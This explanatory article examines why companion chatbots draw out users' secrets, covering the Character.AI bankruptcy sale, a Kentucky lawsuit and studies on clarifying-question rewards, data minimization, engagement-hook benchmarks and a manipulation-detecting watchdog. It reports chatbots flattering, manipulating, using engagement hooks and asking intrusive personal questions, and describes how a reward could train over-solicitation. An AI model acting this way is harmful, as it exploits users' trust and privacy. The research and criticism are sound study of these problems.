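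Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a comment reproduced in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. This is a slight overstatement, because Judge Shannon can restrict or block the transfer and will have the ombudsman's advice. The company has said that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining high privacy standards, and the judge could make maintaining those standards a condition of the sale.

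### What the price shows about motive

The sale is good evidence that a buyer wants the chats. Smirks and Pangs required their transfer in its contract, so it apparently didn't want the app without them.

The value of the chats is much harder to estimate. The cash part of the bid comes to about $1.30 for each of the roughly 19 million American accounts left after excluding minors', but the buyer is also getting the brand, the app, the AI models and accounts in other countries. Working out how much the chats added to the price would require a bid for the platform without them, and nobody seems to have disclosed one.

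A buyer could also want the chat histories mainly to keep customers, since many users would probably leave if their characters forgot everything. In that case, part of the price of the data would reflect users' engagement and have little to do with their secrets.

Even a high price for the chats wouldn't show why the chatbots had encouraged people to confide, because information that a service needs can later become valuable to someone else. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its customers' personal data became an asset in the sale, but the company had asked for their saliva because it couldn't test their DNA without it.

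The timing also makes the sale a poor explanation for the chatbots' behavior. Character.AI's characters had been getting users to confide in them for years before the bankruptcy, and probably no one designed them to do so to raise the price of a bankruptcy sale.

Training is a more plausible motive, because the company could benefit from the chats while it was still in business. But training would not necessarily require real secrets. A model that has to play a heartbroken character can learn as much from an invented divorce as from a real one, if both are well written. A company that wanted training data would therefore have a reason to encourage long, emotional conversations, but it would have much less reason than an advertiser to care whether users were telling the truth about themselves.

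Kentucky's complaint comes closest to alleging a motive. The attorney general says that Character Technologies collected and monetized emotional disclosures "for the purpose of training and improving their proprietary LLM", as well as to earn subscription revenue. That would support the data explanation if he could prove it. However, in the passages making this claim, he cites no internal message, instruction or experiment, and gives no example of a character asking a personal question.

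His claim that the company repurposed data retroactively is also hard to reconcile with this motive. If the company decided to train on people's chats only after collecting them, its desire for training data can't explain why its characters drew out those disclosures. It could explain later disclosures, if the company then changed its characters or models to encourage more.

Other parts of the complaint support different explanations. Coleman alleges that the company designed its characters to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing, and it charged $9.99 a month for a premium subscription. He also quotes a company help page that described characters as "good at pretending to be real" because they imitate how people talk. A character that behaves like a close friend tends to invite confidences, whatever the company does with them.

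Users also wrote many of the characters, giving each a name, a description and some sample dialogue. A therapist character might promise secrecy because its creator wanted a convincing therapist and the model added the promise to fit the role. If the company had wanted to collect data systematically, it would more likely have used the model's training or instructions shared by all the characters. The public evidence in the lawsuit and the bankruptcy includes neither an instruction to seek personal facts nor a reward for obtaining them.

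Character Technologies reportedly told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied to it. Those records could help establish whether the company used chats without permission, though they probably wouldn't explain why its characters behaved as they did. Any internal tests would be more useful, especially if they measured how much users disclosed to different versions of a character. The company may have had to describe some of its testing in its answers to the FTC's orders.

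Kentucky's lawyers used some of the company's confidential documents to write the complaint, then redacted the details from the public version. Most of the redacted passages appear to deal with users' ages and harmful chats, not data collection. The attorney general has reserved the right to challenge the redactions, so some of the documents could still become public.

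## Training a model to ask only for what the task needs

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that a model earns only for getting facts from users that their task needs. If the reward works, a developer could train a chatbot to ask clarifying questions without also training it to ask intrusive ones.

The team from Zhejiang University, Ant Group and City University of Hong Kong worried that chatbots ask too little. Over half of the 5,000 real queries they analyzed lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

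Training a chatbot never to ask about anything personal would be a bad solution, because a chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess, which can make its answers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models' accuracy fell by 39% when users gave their instructions in fragments. They also cite a medical study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 94.9% to 34.5%, a drop they attribute to incomplete descriptions of symptoms.

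### How VagueBench marks what a task needs

The researchers built a benchmark called VagueBench from more than 100,000 queries that users of a commercial assistant had agreed to share for research. They removed greetings, unsafe requests, messages that made sense only in context, and queries with too little detail. This left 4,930 complete queries, about 5% of the total.

A language model then listed the user's goals and the details in each query. In a request for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, the summary is the goal, and the bullet points and economic focus are details. On average, a query had 1.4 goals and 4.6 details.

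Next, the researchers made two vaguer versions of each query. One hid only the goal. The other also hid most of the details, leaving something like "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers knew what they had removed, they could check whether a model's questions recovered it.

Another language model played the user. In one example, the chatbot sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food", while the simulated user has a list of preferences that specifies a business dinner near University Avenue for about $120 a head, preferably in a private room. The simulated user gives the budget if the chatbot asks for it, but answers questions about anything not on the list with something like "you decide for me".

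This makes questions easy to score automatically, but the list records what people wrote, which may differ from what the answer requires. Zhang and colleagues say their reward credits only information "causally required for the final answer", but their labelling procedure doesn't test this by removing a fact and checking whether the answer gets worse.

Two graduate students judged whether 100 of the vague queries warranted a clarifying question, and both said yes for at least 96% of them. But they judged whole queries, not individual facts. They also saw the complete versions, which would have made the gaps easier to notice.

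As a result, the list can include too much or too little. If someone wrote that their husband had just left them, then asked which sleeping pills they could buy without a prescription, the list could include the husband leaving, and the model would earn credit for asking about the marriage. If someone else asked about a painkiller and forgot to mention their kidney disease, the model would earn nothing for asking about their kidneys, although a good pharmacist would ask.

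### The reward for a medication question

To train a model, the researchers first map out many possible conversations. At each point, a language model proposes several questions, the simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each answer. Conversations that uncover the same facts lead to the same point on the map. The researchers call the whole method DialogGRPO.

Each useful question gets a reward with two parts:

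reward = α × (number of new facts, up to a cap) + *Q*

The first part rewards a question for the listed facts that the user reveals in reply. *Q* is the average value of the conversations that could follow, where each conversation's value is the final answer's F1 score minus a small penalty, λ, for every question asked. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and it falls if the answer omits listed facts or makes assumptions that the list doesn't support. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average *Q* at that point minus λ, because it wasted a turn.

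The person and numbers in this example are invented. A 72-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" The model is given only that question. The list of missing facts includes his age and the warfarin but not his marriage. Suppose α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, the cap is two facts, and an answer based on both missing facts would get a perfect F1 of 1.

If the model asks his age, it gets 0.1 for one new fact. It then needs one more question, about his medicines, so *Q* is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. Asking about the medicines first gives the same result. Asking about his marriage uncovers nothing on the list, so it gets 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90.

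| The model asks about | New listed facts | Reward | Reward compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| His age | 1 | 0.10 + 0.95 = 1.05 | +0.71 |
| His other medicines | 1 | 0.10 + 0.95 = 1.05 | +0.71 |
| His marriage | 0 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1.41 |

The last column is each reward minus the average of the three (1.00), divided by their standard deviation (about 0.07). The model then learns to imitate all three questions, weighting each by *e*^(*x*/β), where *x* is the question's number in the last column and β is a setting that controls how far the model can move from its original behavior.

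If β is 1, the two useful questions have a weight of 2.03 each and the marriage question has a weight of 0.24. A model that could ask only these three questions, and asked each exactly in proportion to its weight, would ask the marriage question about 6% of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 would reduce this to less than 1%.

The reward is the same for his age and his medicines, although the warfarin matters much more because taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. Because the formula doesn't measure how private a subject is, the marriage question loses points only for wasting a turn, and a question about his favorite color would lose just as many.

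The model can also ask about his marriage without penalty by adding that question to a useful one. "How old are you, what other medicines do you take, and are you happily married?" earns 0.2 + 1, or 1.20, because it uncovers both listed facts, and it would earn the same without the part about marriage.

The model that proposes questions for the map is shown which facts are missing, so it would probably suggest very few questions about anyone's marriage. The model in training may therefore get little practice avoiding intrusive questions. A developer could fix this by adding intrusive questions to the map and giving them a larger penalty.

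Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of training could also steer a model into "over-soliciting personal information unnecessary for the task". A company could easily do this by adding marital status to the list. The model would then get credit for asking about marriage, and answers that ignored the user's marriage would score lower. The researchers recommend that companies restrict what a model can ask for, audit its questions on sensitive subjects, and give users a clear way to decline.

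### What the training changed

The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B model and tested it on 250 complete queries and their vaguer versions. The table shows how often the model's first response was a question.

| Version of the model | Goal hidden | Goal and most details hidden | Complete query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
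| Trained to imitate the highest-scoring conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With only a prompt, the model asked questions almost as often when it had everything it needed as when it didn't. A company that tells its chatbot to ask more questions, as xAI did with Grok's conspiracy theorist, could therefore get many unnecessary ones without intending to. The researchers didn't classify the questions by subject, so some may have been about formatting and others about people's lives.

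Training made the model much better at choosing when to ask. Zhang and colleagues say it did so "without over-asking on complete queries". That is nearly right, though the trained model asked questions on 13 of the 250 complete queries, compared with four for the original.

Training the model to imitate the highest-scoring conversations produced most of the improvement, so a developer might not need the more complicated method. Both methods need a good list of what each task requires, since the scores depend on it.

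The answers improved too. The average F1 score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest queries and from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete ones. The model had almost nothing to ask about in the complete queries, so better questions can't explain the whole improvement.

The training carried over less well to other tests. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia-style questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of those with several possible meanings, up from 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results are probably an upper bound, because real users may be less helpful than the simulated one, which always answered relevant questions.

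Even for the vaguest queries, the untrained models rarely asked questions. GPT-5.4 did so 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. This counts against the innocent explanation for personal questions, which is that chatbots have a general habit of getting the facts first. If a chatbot rarely asks about someone's budget before recommending a restaurant but often asks about their love life, that habit probably isn't the reason.

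### Finding the least a model needs to be told

A better list would contain only facts that affect the answer. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) presents a way to find them. The method starts with a message full of personal details and searches for the least revealing version that keeps the usefulness of a particular model's response at or above a minimum level, γ.

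The method can keep each sensitive detail, make it vaguer or remove it. "New York", for example, could become "a city in the U.S." or a blank label. The search has two stages:

1. It removes each detail on its own, then tries a vaguer version. If both spoil the response, the detail has to stay.
2. It hides everything else as thoroughly as possible and tests the result. If the response isn't good enough, it tries slightly more revealing versions, in order of privacy, and stops at the first one that works.

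For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judges whether the new response is as good as the original. For multiple-choice questions, the model must answer correctly five times in a row. A smaller model decides which of two versions is more private. Its choices matched people's judgments 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when at least four in five people agreed with one another.

On real, open-ended messages, GPT-5 did not need most of the personal details. The search removed 85.7% of them, made 8.6% vaguer and kept 5.7%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, it had to keep 69.7%.

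Zhou and colleagues put the hidden details back into the finished response before judging it, so the GPT-5 figure doesn't mean that most of the details were pointless. A letter to a landlord needs the landlord's name, for example, but the model can leave a blank for software on the user's device to fill in. The researchers also chose messages with at least three personal details, so the figure may not apply to typical requests.

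In the ibuprofen example, the search might end with "an adult who takes a blood thinner". The model could then give the right warning without the man's exact age or the name of the drug. A developer could run this search on thousands of complete queries and put only the details that remain on the list for Zhang and colleagues' reward. If someone had mentioned their marriage for no reason, the search would probably remove it, and the model would no longer be rewarded for asking about it.

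This standard would depend on the model, because a weak model needs more details to give a good answer. A list based on its needs could justify more personal questions than one based on GPT-5's. The search also can't add a fact the user never mentioned, such as the forgotten kidney disease. For medical questions, pharmacists could write several versions of each case, with and without kidney disease, so the developer could see which facts change the right answer.

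Models from small to frontier did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tried the seemingly easier approach of asking them what information they needed. The models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them. The researchers suggest that models "may lack awareness of what information they actually need". An instruction to ask only necessary questions might therefore fail even if the model tries to follow it.

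### Models trained to interview people

The whole purpose of some conversations is to get information. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) want to build "information elicitation agents", which ask questions on behalf of an institution. They collected 2,281 conversations between people, including oral history interviews, court proceedings, academic interviews and journalism. Most were oral histories, and the average conversation had 171 turns.

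They used these conversations to train language models to ask questions more like a human interviewer. Part of the work rewarded the model for how informative the other person's replies were. Each question also gets credit for later replies, though more distant ones usually count less. An easy opening question can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a revealing answer ten minutes later.

VagueBench lists the facts to find, and the model should stop asking questions once it has them. De Lima and Yang instead want the agent to gather as much valuable information as it can over the conversation, and the institution's goals determine what is valuable. This makes sense for an oral historian, whose interviewee has agreed to talk about their life. On a companion app, the same method could teach a chatbot to keep uncovering more about someone who only wanted company.

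The project shows that developers have public data and methods for training chatbots this way, but not that any companion app does so. If an app's developers used a reward like this, they would have a hard time arguing that their chatbot's questions were accidental.

### Rules and a test for engagement hooks

Companies can also write rules against prying, but a model may not follow them if its training rewards something else. OpenAI had guidelines against flattery, for example, but GPT-4o still flattered people. A model could likewise break a rule against intrusive questions if such questions earned it better ratings, so someone has to test how it behaves.

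Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *EUDAIMONIA*. After consulting psychologists and people who work on safety at AI companies, they wrote rules against chatbots encouraging unhealthy intimacy, dependence or prolonged use. The benchmark checks nine of these rules. For example, a chatbot shouldn't invent a personal history, present itself as a replacement for human relationships or use *engagement hooks*, tactics for keeping people talking longer than they need to.

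The researchers took 322 opening messages from WildChat and had language models write another 647 based on real ones. Each tested model replied to the messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether its replies broke the relevant requirements. The researchers also tested some models on 229 conversations of two to five turns.

| Model | Violations in replies to opening messages | Violations in longer conversations |
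|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% | Not tested |

These rates cover all nine requirements. They are much higher than users would see in ordinary chats, because the researchers chose messages that had already led older models to break the rules. The rates for longer conversations are higher partly because a model fails a check if any reply breaks the requirement.

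For engagement hooks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 had a violation rate of 36.3%. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of the 26 models, more than 50 percentage points below the highest.

Scores for hooks are among the less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the models' relevant replies, but GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. Claude's verdicts matched those of human annotators 82.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-5.4. Paraphrasing some of the messages also changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons.

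The test doesn't directly detect intrusive questions. The judge's instructions for hooks list eight tactics, such as cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and promises to always be available. Asking about someone's private life isn't one of them, and the other requirements don't cover it either. A judge might still count such a question as a hook, because the general definition covers any tactic that extends a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

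In an example on the project's website, *Evaluating Undesirable Dynamics In AI*, a user declares their love to Grok 4. Grok replies that the user holds a special place in its heart, then asks, "what was it about me that made you feel this way?" The site counts six violations in the reply, but the benchmark has no category for the question, which could easily draw out more personal information than anything else Grok wrote.

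Grok 4.7's good result is also weak evidence about Grok's companions. Huang and colleagues sent each message without a system prompt, so they tested the model without a character like Ani. The judge's instructions exempt a chatbot if the user asked for a companion, which could excuse much of what companion apps do. A similar test could compare the same model with and without a companion's prompt, and a tenth requirement could cover personal questions.

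### A watchdog for conversations

A company must choose to act on benchmark results, but a user could run a separate program that watches the chatbot. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a cartoon dog sits beside the chat. The dog barks and shows a warning when a language model detects manipulation in the chatbot's message.

In a test of the watchdog, 150 American adults used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them ten times, for example by describing a worse and more expensive hotel much more warmly than a better one. People without the watchdog went along with 71.7% of these attempts, compared with 53.7% for people who got warnings they could dismiss.

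Making people write a response to each warning didn't seem to help. They complied 63.0% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

People could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings didn't significantly change this. User complaints are therefore a poor way to find out how often chatbots pry, because people may answer a manipulative question without reporting it.

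The dog barks at five things: flattery, favoritism toward a brand, claims to human experience, harmful advice and "sneaking". None is specifically about intrusive questions. Harmful advice includes encouraging people to disregard privacy, as when the chatbot suggested putting client names in a presentation. Sneaking may be closer, because it includes introducing a topic the user never raised as if it followed naturally. This fits the chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial that moved from talking about dancing with squirrels to asking who the user lived with.

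Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured whether people followed recommendations, not whether they disclosed anything, so it isn't clear that the dog's bark would stop someone from answering a personal question. The warnings were also often wrong. People who saw them while chatting got about four false alarms in 28 messages, counting a warning as false if it came where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation. After a few false alarms, some users might start ignoring the warnings.

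The classifier that detects prying questions also creates a privacy problem, because it has to read the user's private conversations, such as one about their marriage. In the experiment, the classifier ran on a system hosted by the researchers. They chose a freely available model partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device, which would avoid sharing the same secrets with another organization.

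### Companions, operators and guesses

These methods work best when the user wants a specific task done. Zhang and colleagues removed greetings and other messages without a self-contained request because those messages had no complete version to compare a model's questions with. Much of the conversation on companion apps consists of such messages. If a user writes "I'm home", a list can't be used to decide whether asking about their day is necessary.

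A developer could limit companion chatbots to asking about subjects the user has already raised. This would stop a chatbot from asking about someone's marriage before that person had mentioned it. But as with Meta's reported rules for follow-up messages, the people who had confided the most would still get the most personal questions.

The app could instead let users choose which subjects it may ask about and change those choices later. Those choices would still reveal something, since a user who turns off questions about divorce gives the company a strong hint. A general setting for "no personal questions unless I bring up the subject" would reveal less, but it would also block some questions that lonely users might like.

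An operator could override a model's training with a system prompt, much as Zhan and colleagues got reluctant models to collect personal information. A developer should therefore test the trained model with prompts that tell it to pry, as well as with ordinary requests.

The developer could also put a filter outside the model to block questions about certain subjects before the user sees them. The filter would be harder for an operator to override if the developer controlled it. When the developer and operator are the same company, as with Replika, an outside auditor or regulator would need to make sure the filter stayed on.

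A model may learn a lot about a user without asking anything. If a woman asks for help planning a weekend and mentions that her ex has the children, the model can infer that she is separated and perhaps that she will be alone. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate how much models can infer from what they write, and often try to hide this information in ways that don't work, such as paraphrasing.

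Penalizing questions could make this worse by encouraging the model to guess. If the chatbot guesses about the woman's separation without saying so, she loses the chance to decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues' reward discourages unsupported guesses by lowering the answer's F1 score. But a correct guess would presumably raise the score, even if the fact was very private, because it would match the list.
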